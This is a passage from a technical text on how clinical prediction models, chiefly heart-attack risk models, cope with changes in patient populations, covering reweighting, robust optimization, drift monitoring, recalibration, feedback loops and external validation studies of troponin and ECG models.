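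The weights become very large where future patients are common and past patients are rare. If people aged 80 or over make up 1% of 1,000 past patients and 40% of future ones, each of the 10 older past patients gets a weight of 40. Together they carry 40% of the total weight, so one unusual case among them can substantially change the model. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 61, so a weighted average over the 1,000 patients is about as precise as a plain average over 61.

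Small differences across many features also compound. If 100 unrelated yes-or-no features are each present in 50% of past patients and 60% of future ones, each feature multiplies a patient's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the effective sample size falls to about a fiftieth of the original. The practitioner can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the mismatch she wanted to remove. With a cap of 10, the older patients would account for 14% of the weight instead of 40%.

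Reweighting can't help if the past data contain no patients of the relevant kind. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded everyone aged 80 or over, so their data can't be reweighted to represent those patients. Weighting by recorded features also can't undo selective testing that depended on something unrecorded, as the ECG simulation showed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies the two problems together, using admissions to US intensive-care units. In one experiment, the researchers used real features but simulated the outcomes and the missing labels. This let them compare each estimate of a model's performance with the true value, which a practitioner reweighting her own data can't do.

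### Several plausible populations

The future patients' features may also be unknown. In this invented example, two groups of patients have identical records, so the model must give everyone the same predicted risk, p. In the first group, 5% of patients are having a heart attack, and in the second, 25% are. The first group makes up 90% of the past data and the second makes up 10%, but the future mix could be anything.

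In a group with heart-attack rate r, the average squared loss is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The last term, r(1 − r), is the loss that remains even if the prediction equals the group's true rate. It is 0.0475 in the first group and 0.1875 in the second. The other term, (p − r)², is the regret, the extra loss compared with the best prediction for that group.

| Criterion | Predicted risk | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Regret, first group | Regret, second group | Average loss in the past mix |
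|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average loss | 7% | 0.0479 | 0.2199 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0651 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 15% | 0.0575 | 0.1975 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0715 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 25% | 0.0875 | 0.1875 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0975 |

Minimizing the average loss gives a predicted risk equal to the overall rate, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives 25%, because the second group has the larger loss at every predicted risk below 50%, and its loss is smallest at 25%. The answer would still be 25% if the first group's rate were 1% or 10%. Outcomes in the second group are harder to predict, and worst-case loss does not separate this unavoidable difficulty from error that a better model could remove. Worst-case regret subtracts the unavoidable part first, so both groups affect the answer, which is 15%, halfway between their rates.

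The conflict would mostly disappear if the record showed which group a patient belonged to. Minimizing either the average loss or the worst-case regret would then give predictions of 5% for the first group and 25% for the second. Minimizing the worst-case loss would also give 25% for the second group, but the prediction for the first could be anything up to about 42%, because the first group's loss would still be smaller than the second's.

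Knowing something about the future mix also helps. If the practitioner is confident the second group will make up between 5% and 30% of patients, the overall rate will be between 6% and 11%. Minimizing worst-case loss then gives a prediction of 11%, and minimizing worst-case regret gives 8.5%, both much closer to the ordinary answer. Guarding against many unlikely populations makes a model perform worse on the likely ones.

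*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies worst-case loss to groups of patients who had different combinations of tests. The shares of these groups in the records reflect what doctors happened to order at the time, and ordering habits change. The method, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), looks for the model f that solves

min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g · L_g(f),

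where L_g is the loss in group g and λ_g is that group's share of a possible future population. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so the worst population always consists entirely of the worst-performing group. This is the criterion that chose 25% in the example, and it has the same weakness when some groups are harder to predict than others.

### Relations that hold at every hospital

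A practitioner with data from several hospitals can look for relations between features and outcome that hold in all of them, and hope that they also hold in the next one. For example, a missing troponin result means different things at different hospitals. A model that relies on it will overestimate risk at some hospitals and underestimate it at others, and the practitioner can use these errors to identify which relation to distrust.

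Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried this with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the US, Europe and China. Their method adds a penalty to the squared loss. For each database e with n_e observations, the penalty is

(γ − 1) · n_e · (average error in e)².

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the model towards having the same average error everywhere. The researchers expect this to favour causal relations. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so in every hospital, but the link between receiving those drugs and dying depends on which patients doctors give them to.

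On databases not used for training, the penalty lowered the mean squared error of the tree-based model for predicting the next day's creatinine by about 1% at four databases and about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, the one least like the rest. These reductions are small, but for some databases and models a developer would have needed about twice as many local patients to match the penalized model as to match the unpenalized one.

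Those gains depend on a good value of γ, which is difficult to choose in advance. It is hardest to choose from the training data when the new hospital is very different, which is also when the penalty needs to be strongest. Choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for such hospitals.

### Special methods against plain training

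*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of such methods as patient data change over time. It used MIMIC-IV data on adult intensive-care patients to predict four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week. Neural networks trained on data from 2008–2010 performed worse on data from 2017–2019, most clearly for sepsis, where the AUC fell by 0.090.

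The researchers then trained networks on 2008–2016 data with several special methods and compared the results with plain training on the same data. One method was group DRO, and others were designed to make patients from different years indistinguishable to the network's final layer, or to find an internal summary of the record for which the same classifier was best in every period. Some methods also used the features, but not the outcomes, of up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019.

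Guo and colleagues translated the sepsis results into expected errors among 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, at a risk threshold of 10%.

| Training data | Test data | False alarms | Missed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, adapted with unlabelled recent patients | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
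| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Adding six years of data raised the AUC on recent patients by up to 0.049 across the four tasks. The special methods made little further difference, and some did worse than plain training. The abstract gives a range of AUC differences from −0.003 to 0.050 without stating which sign favours the special methods, but the results section describes all the differences as relatively small. Training on 2017–2019 patients alone raised the AUC by up to 0.071 over the 2008–2016 model, with fewer than half as many patients. For some outcomes, recent data mattered more than the method or the number of patients.

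More recent methods look better, at least in tests run by their inventors. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduce ADAPT in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* and test it on predicting suicide attempts within a year. ADAPT fits a separate model to each past year and treats mixtures of these models as possible futures. It discards the mixtures that predict current patients badly, then minimizes the worst-case loss over the rest. This is the same idea as limiting the second group's share to between 5% and 30%.

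The researchers trained models at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and tested them there and at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. The figures below are average AUCs.

| Training method | Boston, same year | Duke, same year | Boston 2020, older models | Duke 2020, older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
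| Latest year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

Maximin guards against every mixture of past years, including the obsolete ones, and it came last in every column. A practitioner choosing a model for its stability would still have picked maximin, because over eight years it lost only 5.2% of its advantage over chance, compared with 7.7% for ADAPT and 12.1% for pooling. It lost less mainly because it started with a smaller advantage.

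ADAPT's AUC was 0.015 to 0.035 higher than that of plain pooled training, which would be a worthwhile gain if other teams reproduced it. AUC was the only metric reported, and it does not measure whether the predicted risks stayed accurate. Plain pooling gives a patient from 2005 as much weight as one from last year, so weighting recent patients more heavily might have narrowed the difference.

*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) also reports more encouraging results than the 2022 comparison. It covers moves between US regions and from earlier patients to those admitted after 2021. The established adaptation methods beat an unadapted model in both cases, though the simplest barely did, and methods that trained on their own predictions were less reliable. Special methods can therefore beat plain training, but the gains are usually small and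 vary with the task. The practitioner should first collect more varied and more recent data, and use a special method only if it beats plain training on a hospital or year kept out of training.

### Foundation models for health records

A practitioner can use more varied data by starting from a foundation model trained on the health records of millions of patients. She then needs only a few labelled patients of her own to adapt it.

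Evidence is mixed on whether foundation models for health records perform well at new institutions. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that they routinely perform substantially worse there. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that one model, EHR-FM, performed well when moved from one national health system to another. More than 20% of the medical codes did not match at first. After the researchers aligned them, EHR-FM needed only a handful of local examples and outperformed a model of similar size that other developers had trained on 2.57 million local patients at Stanford.

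The two accounts are compatible if much of the loss comes from codes that mean different things in different places. But EHR-FM also differs from the Stanford model in design, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the benefit comes from foreign data and how much from a better network.

Londschien and colleagues cite work by Burger and colleagues on a foundation model for intensive care, in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. For a hospital with 500 labelled patients, finding 500 more could therefore be easier than quadrupling the outside data.

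### A simulated mass-casualty emergency

Some changes are too rare to appear in anyone's records. In *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026) simulated a Boston emergency department to test models under a mass-casualty incident. Simulated patients arrive, wait for beds and staff, have tests and leave. The models predict at triage whether a patient will stay more than four hours, so the study doesn't test heart-attack prediction.

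The researchers simulated four-day surges with more arrivals, fewer clinicians or slower laboratory tests, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. These results are averages for a gradient-boosting model, except the share of long stays, which is a median.

| Scenario | Patients who stay over four hours | Share of long stays predicted | Long stays missed per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 75% | 95% | 4.1 |
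| 20% more arrivals | 87% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 88% | 92% | 7.2 |
| Laboratory tests take 20 minutes longer | 89% | 92% | 7.2 |

Precision, the share of predicted long stays that were long, rose from 79% to about 90% because long stays were more common, not because the model was better.

The simulation draws its patients from ordinary records, so none have crush injuries or burns. It tests how crowding affects familiar kinds of patients. This is a relation shift, because patients with the same features now stay longer. A model that included the number of people waiting as a feature might have performed better.

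Crowding affects the recorded outcome for heart attacks. If overstretched doctors order fewer catheterizations, fewer patients have a stent on record, although just as many need one. The practitioner could run a similar simulation to estimate how much error this causes in a model trained on revascularization.

### Detecting failure before outcomes arrive

Thirty-day outcomes take at least 30 days to collect, and a model can do harm in the meantime. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that needs only the new patients' features. It is based on how much alternative versions of the model disagree:

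1. During training, the final layer learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, so the monitor can draw many slightly different versions of the model.
2. On batches of held-out past patients, the monitor compares each version's predictions with the main model's and records the largest rate of disagreement. Repeating this shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. On each batch of new patients, it measures the largest disagreement again and raises an alarm if the figure is unusually high, for example above 90% of the past values.

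The researchers tested the monitor on a public heart-disease dataset that treats each hospital as a different population. The model is known to do worse when it is moved from one hospital to another. They set the false-alarm rate at 10%. The table gives the share of failures that D3M and two other methods detected.

| Monitor | 10 new patients | 20 new patients | 50 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
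| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier that tells new patients from old | 15% | 51% | 98% |

D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 patients. The test also favours monitors that react to any change, because every change in it was harmful. On a separate set of hospital records, where the model's performance barely fell over time, D3M raised few false alarms. It also has a practical advantage, because it doesn't need the original training data once the model is in use, and hospitals may not be allowed to share those data.

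An alarm rate of 10% may be too high in practice. A hospital that checked once a week would have about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

A monitor that uses only features can't detect a change in the risk for patients with given features if the mix of features stays the same. The mass-casualty simulation is close to this case, because the patients' features came from ordinary records and only the length of their stays changed. The practitioner therefore still needs to collect some outcomes, ideally from a random sample of patients so that doctors' choice of whom to test does not distort them.

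### Recalibrating or refitting

Once outcomes arrive, the smallest update multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. It needs the least data because only one number has to be estimated. When risks are low, the standard error of that factor's logarithm is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of heart attacks. With 25 heart attacks, the 95% interval runs from about two thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. With 100, the interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. If 2% of patients are having a heart attack, it takes about 1,250 patients to observe 25 heart attacks and 5,000 to observe 100.

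A single factor can't change the order of the patients, so it can't restore an AUC that has fallen because the features now relate differently to the outcome. The practitioner has to change how the model uses the features, which takes more data. Londschien and colleagues refitted their tree-based models by keeping each tree's splits and adjusting only the values at its leaves. They then measured how many local patients each approach needed.

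With very few local patients, the outside model did best unchanged, but with more, it did best when refitted. Once there were enough local patients, a model trained only on them did just as well, and the outside data no longer helped. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients when predicting creatinine or lactate. The practitioner would probably need more patients than these figures, because each intensive-care patient supplied many observations and heart attacks among emergency patients are rarer than most of the events in that study.

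Between a single factor and a full refit, Xiong, Guo and Cai (2026), in *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer*, propose an update of the form

new prediction = b₀ × old prediction + b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂ + …

Their method, GUARD, estimates these coefficients from a few recent labelled patients and borrows from older periods or other hospitals. It takes account of how precisely it can estimate each source's coefficients, so it borrows more when today's data are scarce and the older data are reliable. If it only minimized the worst-case extra loss compared with today's best update, it would return that update, which has no extra loss in any population. The researchers report that, for rheumatoid arthritis, GUARD needed only a small number of labelled records a year and stayed accurate for several years, while simpler updates degraded sharply.

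### When the model changes the outcomes

A model that prompts treatment changes what happens to patients, and those patients become the next training set. The future distribution Q, treated so far as independent of the model, then depends on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this problem, writes the distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. Each retraining changes θ, which changes the distribution again.

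Treatment hid asthmatics' risk in the pneumonia data, and treatment prompted by a deployed model can likewise hide patients' risk in the data used to retrain it. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would have a major cardiac event within 30 days if untreated, and 10% if treated. Doctors treat the group only if the model predicts a risk of 20% or more, and the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's patients.

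| Year | Predicted risk | Treated? | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | No | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | No | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 10% |

Each retrained model is accurate for last year's patients but wrong about what this year's patients need. Training on all the years so far only delays the problem. The group's predicted risk would be 40%, 25% and 20% in years 2 to 4, and would fall to 17.5% in year 5, when doctors would stop treating them.

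The example also shows a danger in routine recalibration. In year 2, the model predicts a 40% risk, which is correct for untreated patients, but the hospital records 10% because the treatment worked. The model therefore appears to overestimate risk fourfold, and an automatic correction would remove the warning that led to the treatment.

With a label that depends on testing, the feedback can instead confirm the model's mistakes. Suppose two groups have the same rate of blockages, but the first model ranks one group slightly higher and doctors test only that group. If the hospital records untested patients as negative, every later model will rank the other group even lower. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the general pattern a sampling feedback loop, in which a population can eventually disappear from the training data. It also describes a self-fulfilling prediction of death,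 in which clinicians who see a high predicted risk may offer supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier studies in which naive updating made models worse. In some of them, people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and its false-positive rate rose when it later trained on the cases it had influenced. The size of this effect in an emergency department depends on how well the treatment works and how often doctors follow the model, so the feedback will be weak if doctors ignore most alerts.

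The practitioner should therefore record every prediction, whether staff saw it, and what they did. Hiding the prediction for a random share of patients would give the most useful comparison, and this is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help. If she didn't do this, she would have to estimate what would have happened without treatment, and the doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating would bias that estimate.

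### Rules for planned updates

Both papers by Xiong and co-workers list regulation among the obstacles to frequent retraining. In the US, however, a manufacturer can get permission for some updates in advance. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol.

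A yearly recalibration would suit such a plan. The manufacturer could specify where the outcomes come from, how many heart attacks it needs before it updates the model, how large a correction it will accept, and which test the new version must pass. The protocol should also explain how the manufacturer will handle patients whose treatment the model influenced, since otherwise an authorized update could remove a correct warning. Switching the model from predicting heart attacks to predicting deaths would probably need a new submission, because the plan must keep the device within its original intended use.

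## How heart-attack models perform at other hospitals and in trials

Before a hospital plans updates to a model, it needs to know how well the model works on patients who weren't used to develop it. Researchers have tested heart-attack models this way since the 1980s. Lee Goldman and colleagues used data on 1,379 patients with chest pain at two US hospitals to build a computer protocol, a series of branching questions about symptoms, history and the ECG. In 1988 they reported its results for 4,770 later patients at six hospitals, four of them community hospitals. The protocol identified 88.0% of heart attacks, and doctors deciding whom to admit to the coronary care unit identified 87.8%. Its specificity was 74%, compared with 71% for the doctors. The team calculated that following the protocol would have cut coronary-care admissions of patients without a heart attack by 11.5%. They did not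 observe this reduction, because doctors made the real decisions during the test.

### Four models built around troponin

Troponin results were not available for Goldman's protocol, but four recent models use them to estimate the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients without STEMI. Their developers trained them on adjudicated diagnoses.

| Model | Inputs besides troponin | Heart attacks it predicts | AUC in the original study | AUC elsewhere |
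|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI3 | Age, sex, time between samples | Type 1, and clots in a stent | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| CoDE-ACS | 12 others, including time since symptoms began | Type 1 | – | 0.953 |
| ARTEMIS, one sample | Age, sex, ECG, risk factors, time since symptoms began | Types 1 and 2 | – | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| ARTEMIS, two samples | Similar, plus time between samples | Types 1 and 2 | – | 0.92 to 0.98 |
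| FAST-NSTEMI, one sample | Age, sex, ECG, creatinine, time since pain began | Types 1 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| FAST-NSTEMI, two samples | The same, plus time between samples | Types 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These AUCs are high and drop little from one place to another. But they don't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, or how many heart attacks a hospital would miss if it sent home everyone below the model's threshold.

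MI3's figure of 0.963 comes from its 2019 study of 11,011 patients, as listed in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*. The later test, *Validation of the myocardial-ischaemic-injury-index machine learning algorithm*, used 20,761 patients from the High-STEACS trial who had at least two troponin samples. Of these, 62.5% scored below the model's low threshold of 1.6 out of 100. Sensitivity at this threshold was 99.3%, so about 23 of the 3,272 heart attacks fell below it. Another 14.3% of patients scored 49.7 or more, and 70.4% of them were having a heart attack. The model was poorly calibrated in the middle of its range, where scores from 10 to 40 were too low and scores from 65 to 86 were too high. Doctors also find these patients the hardest to diagnose, because many have slightly raised troponin for reasons other than a heart attack.

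When the main complaint was chest pain, 80.3% of scores above the high threshold were correct, but for other complaints only 34.6% were. The model gave all these patients a probability of about half or more, so it badly overestimated risk in those with other complaints. It could not adjust for the difference because the complaint is not one of its inputs. The validation team thinks the difference arose because type 2 heart attacks and other heart-muscle injury were more common among these consecutive patients than in the research cohorts used for training.

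Some of MI3's errors depend on which heart attacks the label counts. If type 2 heart attacks count as positives, the share of high scores that are correct rises from 70.4% to 83.7% and the AUC returns to 0.963, even though the patients' scores are the same. About 390 of the roughly 880 false alarms were type 2 heart attacks. A hospital looking for stent candidates should still count most of those type 2 cases as false alarms.

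The developers of CoDE-ACS trained it on 10,038 High-STEACS patients and tested it on 10,286 patients in seven other cohorts. It classed 61% of the test patients as low probability on arrival, compared with 27% for a fixed troponin threshold. Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing model called FAST-NSTEMI, point out in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* that CoDE-ACS's sensitivity at the rule-out threshold fell below 98% in an outside cohort, so it missed more than one heart attack in 50.

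### ARTEMIS on four continents

Of the four models, ARTEMIS has been tested across the widest geographical area. Neumann, Twerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized diagnosis in suspected myocardial infarction*, built it using data from 2,575 patients in Hamburg and designed it to accept results from any of six high-sensitivity troponin tests. They tested it first on 1,688 patients from Mainz, Koblenz and Hamburg, and then on 23,411 patients in 13 cohorts from nine countries on four continents. The lowest AUC, 0.86, was for a single sample measured on a bedside device.

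Neumann and colleagues report good calibration for ARTEMIS, but they had first recalibrated the model in each outside cohort. Their result shows that a hospital with enough recorded outcomes can make the predicted risks fit its patients, but not that the risks would be reliable without recalibration. The researchers say that ARTEMIS needs calibrating in each setting that uses it.

They also report results at several rule-out thresholds, which show what the practitioner's 2% threshold would mean. The next table uses their pooled figures for the most widely used troponin test and assumes that 117 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, the average rate across the ARTEMIS cohorts.

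| Rule-out threshold | Patients ruled out | Heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, one sample | 308 | 1 |
| 1%, one sample | 410 | 2 |
| 2%, one sample | 485 | 4 |
| 2%, two samples | 656 | 3 |

With one blood sample, raising the cutoff from 0.5% to 2% rules out another 177 patients but misses about three more heart attacks. A second sample improves both figures, but the patient has to wait for it. On the first sample alone, the European guideline's fixed thresholds ruled out only about 15% of patients, so even the strictest setting of ARTEMIS could spare many people the wait. It is unclear how many doctors would send a patient home based on a model's result after one blood test, and nobody had used ARTEMIS to guide care when the study appeared.

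### FAST-NSTEMI in Heidelberg

Champetier and colleagues built FAST-NSTEMI from two international studies of patients with acute chest discomfort. They used 7,011 patients to develop the one-sample model and 1,752 to test it. Two cardiologists independently diagnosed each patient, and in the larger study they agreed on whether the patient had an NSTEMI in 82.2% of cases. The outside test used 4,882 patients at Heidelberg University Hospital. Unlike the developers of the other three models, this team published its code and model, so any hospital can test the model on its own records.

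The paper's abstract describes calibration as good in every dataset, but the results section shows that both models overestimated risk in Heidelberg. The calibration intercept there was −0.82 for the one-sample model and −0.90 for the two-sample model, so the predicted odds were more than twice as high as they should have been. A predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 30%. Heart attacks were rarer in Heidelberg than in the original cohorts (13% of patients against 17%), but that difference accounts for multiplying the odds by only 0.74. The one-sample model's odds had to be multiplied by 0.44, so something else had changed too. The researchers found that the curves fitted well once they corrected the offset, and they suggest that hospitals may need to do the same before using the model.

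Overestimating risk is fairly safe when a model is used to send people home, because the error keeps some healthy patients in the department. It does more harm when the model is used to recommend admission. Both effects appear in the comparison with the European guideline's one-hour pathway among the 1,915 Heidelberg patients who had suitable samples.

| 1,915 patients, 227 heart attacks | FAST-NSTEMI | Guideline pathway |
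|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 1,185 | 1,125 |
| Heart attacks among those ruled out | 4 | 3 |
| Ruled in | 291 | 269 |
| Heart attacks among those ruled in | 183 | 184 |
| Left for observation | 439 | 521 |

(The counts of heart attacks are calculated from the paper's percentages.)

FAST-NSTEMI left 82 fewer patients in the observation group, which would help a crowded department. But it ruled in 22 more patients without identifying any more heart attacks, so the useful gain was the 60 additional patients it ruled out.

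The difference between four missed heart attacks and three is negligible, and the study is too small to show which approach is safer. The paper gives the model's sensitivity as 98.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.6% to 98.8%. An interval that narrow results from using all 1,915 patients as the sample size. Sensitivity concerns only the 227 who were having a heart attack, and using that number gives an interval of about 95.6% to 99.3%. The data are therefore compatible with the model missing anywhere from one heart attack in 140 to one in 23.

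The four models' tests also overlap. High-STEACS supplied the test patients for MI3 and the training patients for CoDE-ACS, and it contributed data to ARTEMIS. The Heidelberg cohort was used to test both ARTEMIS and FAST-NSTEMI. Good results for several models in the same few cohorts are weaker evidence than if each model had been tested at different hospitals.

### Whom the research cohorts leave out

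A model trained on a prospective cohort should transfer better to other hospitals than one trained on routine records. Study staff take blood from every participant at planned times, so patients get troponin tests whether or not a doctor is worried. A single panel then diagnoses every patient using one written definition of a heart attack. In routine records, both the tests and the diagnoses depend partly on the hospital's habits.

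*First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage* describes a model built from routine records in Taiwan that uses 23 laboratory tests from the first blood sample. Of the patients it ruled out, 1.2% were having an NSTEMI. For ARTEMIS with one sample and a 2% threshold, the figure was between 0.4% and 0.9%, depending on the troponin test. This comparison fits the argument but can't prove it, because the two models used different thresholds and the Taiwanese patients were older (mean age 70). The routine records didn't provide a complete cross-section of patients either, since excluding those with STEMI or incomplete data reduced the 54,636 patients who had a troponin test to 15,096.

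Part of the apparent advantage of training on cohorts may come from testing the models on other cohorts, where the data are equally tidy. In Heidelberg, 26% of patients had no recorded time since the pain began. FAST-NSTEMI's developers had excluded such patients from the training data. The share of patients whom the one-sample model could rule in or out fell from 52.4% to 32.1%, which the developers attribute partly to the missing times. The Heidelberg patients were probably also harder to classify, because the guideline's thresholds ruled fewer of them in or out than in the original cohorts. An ordinary emergency department would have more missing data than a university hospital running a study.

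FAST-NSTEMI's developers excluded people on dialysis, people without an ECG, and people with raised troponin whose diagnosis remained unclear after review. These exclusions removed many difficult cases. Everyone in the original cohorts had chest discomfort, so the cohorts would not have included a woman whose heart attack caused only nausea and breathlessness. Only 34% of the participants were women, compared with 46% of the consecutive Scottish patients in the MI3 test.

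Most cohorts also require written consent, and two Swiss-led studies give a rough idea of which patients this excludes. APACE, which supplied most of FAST-NSTEMI's patients, asked for consent. APACE-Light enrolled consecutive patients in Basel without asking, because it used only data from routine care. Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* that heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups (19% and 18%), but STEMI made up 16% of the heart attacks in APACE and 35% in APACE-Light. Patients being rushed to emergency catheterization can't stop to read a consent form, and the researchers name consent as one reason for the gap. It is probably not the only one, because APACE also ran for longer and at more hospitals.

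### ECG models and blocked arteries

That study tested AiTiA MI, a Korean neural network that estimates the probability of a heart attack from the first ECG alone. The researchers ran it unchanged on 12,630 European patients.

| | Korea | APACE | APACE-Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, any heart attack | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STEMI as a share of heart attacks | 40% | 16% | 35% |
| Type 2 as a share of heart attacks | 5% | 20% | 19% |
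| AUC, STEMI | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUC, OMI | – | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The AUC fell much more than in any of the troponin models. A different mix of heart attacks explains some of the fall, because STEMI is easy to see on an ECG and type 2 heart attacks often are not. If the overall AUC is roughly an average over STEMI and other heart attacks, giving the European cohorts Korea's share of STEMI would raise their AUCs to about 0.83 and 0.85. That would close less than half of the gap for APACE and a smaller fraction for APACE-Light. Champetier and colleagues suggest several other causes, including sicker patients, noise in the recordings, and final diagnoses made by emergency physicians in Korea.

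The network overestimated risk among patients it scored above 20% and underestimated it among those it scored below 2%, its rule-out threshold. In the group below 2%, 3.3% of patients in APACE and 2.4% in APACE-Light had heart attacks. The network missed 57 heart attacks in all, 32 of them type 2. The researchers tried lower thresholds, but none gave both a sensitivity and a negative predictive value above 99%.

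A single troponin result identified heart attacks far better than the ECG model did, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.78 in the same APACE patients. Doctors' estimates after 90 minutes, when they had seen the ECG and the first troponin result, had an AUC of 0.86. Adding the ECG model to troponin raised the AUC by 0.01 or 0.02, so for heart attacks in general, an ECG model adds at most a little to a blood test.

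The case for using the network is stronger for blocked arteries, because treatment is urgent and the troponin result may take an hour. At the developers' alarm threshold, the network detected 77% of OMIs in APACE and 78% in APACE-Light, but only about a quarter of its alarms were OMIs. The researchers then looked for a higher threshold at which 70% of alarms would be STEMI or OMI. They found one in APACE-Light, but at that threshold only 58.5% of alarms in APACE were correct, and the number of STEMI or OMI patients detected there fell from 245 to about 162. Raising the threshold reduces needless calls to the catheterization team but misses more blockages, and each hospital should set it using data from its own patients.

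Most of these patients never had the catheterization that an OMI label requires, so Champetier and colleagues used the adjudicated diagnosis. They counted patients without a heart attack as negatives, which is reasonable because a blocked artery should raise troponin within hours. They excluded patients who had a heart attack but no catheterization, since nobody could tell whether an artery was blocked. The OMI results therefore do not cover that group, which probably includes many frail patients.

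A 2026 study from Bolzano, in northern Italy, tested an ECG model for blocked arteries on 1,490 patients and found a sensitivity of 77%, meaning that the model detected 77% of the blocked arteries. Press reports gave a figure of 84%, which is the share of alarms that were true. A hospital needs both figures. For every 100 blocked arteries, a model with these figures would raise 77 true alarms and about 15 false ones, and would miss the other 23 blockages.

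Only 283 of the Bolzano patients had catheterization, so verification bias could affect the 77% sensitivity, depending on how the researchers classed the other 1,207. If they counted uncatheterized patients as having open arteries, a blockage that both the doctors and the model missed would count as a true negative. Suppose there were 100 confirmed blockages and another 12 among the uncatheterized patients (1% of them), and the model flagged none of those 12. The true sensitivity would then be 77 out of 112, or 69%. Repeated troponin tests and follow-up for everyone without a catheterization would make such an error much less likely.

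In a US registry study published in 2025, Queen of Hearts, another ECG model, identified 553 of 601 confirmed heart attacks (92%) from the first ECG, while standard care identified 427 (71%). The registry included only patients for whom doctors had called in the catheterization team for a suspected STEMI, so doctors must have later suspected the 174 heart attacks that standard care missed at first. The comparison suggests that the model could have led to earlier treatment for many of these patients. It can't show how many heart attacks the model would find among patients whom doctors never suspected of having one, or how often the model would raise a false alarm among the far larger number of people with ordinary chest pain.

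### The Australian models and their trial

The best evidence on what happens to patients when doctors use a model comes from South Australia, where researchers built a set of models and then randomized hospitals to use them. The results described so far don't measure this.

Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues (2024) developed the models in *Machine-Learning for Phenotyping and Prognostication of Myocardial Infarction and Injury* mainly from electronic health records. Clinicians assigned each patient a diagnosis under the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction. The diagnostic model first separates patients whose troponin shows an acute pattern from those with normal or steadily raised troponin, then separates type 1 heart attacks from type 2 and from injury without infarction. Another model predicts death or a heart attack within 30 days.

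The model's AUC was 0.992 for recognizing acute injury, 0.955 for recognizing type 1 heart attacks and 0.885 for predicting 30-day events. Doctors define acute injury by a rise or fall in troponin, and the model had every troponin result from the first 24 hours, so it reached 0.992 largely by relearning that definition. Adding the patient's history, ECG and other blood tests to the troponin results did not improve the diagnosis. The model performed less consistently when it had only three hours of data, which is all a doctor deciding at that point would have.

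The test patients came from 26 hospitals, but all the hospitals were in the same state and used the same laboratory service and troponin test. Some of these hospitals had also supplied the training data. The models also tended to underestimate risk, which is worse than overestimating it if doctors use the models to help decide who goes home.

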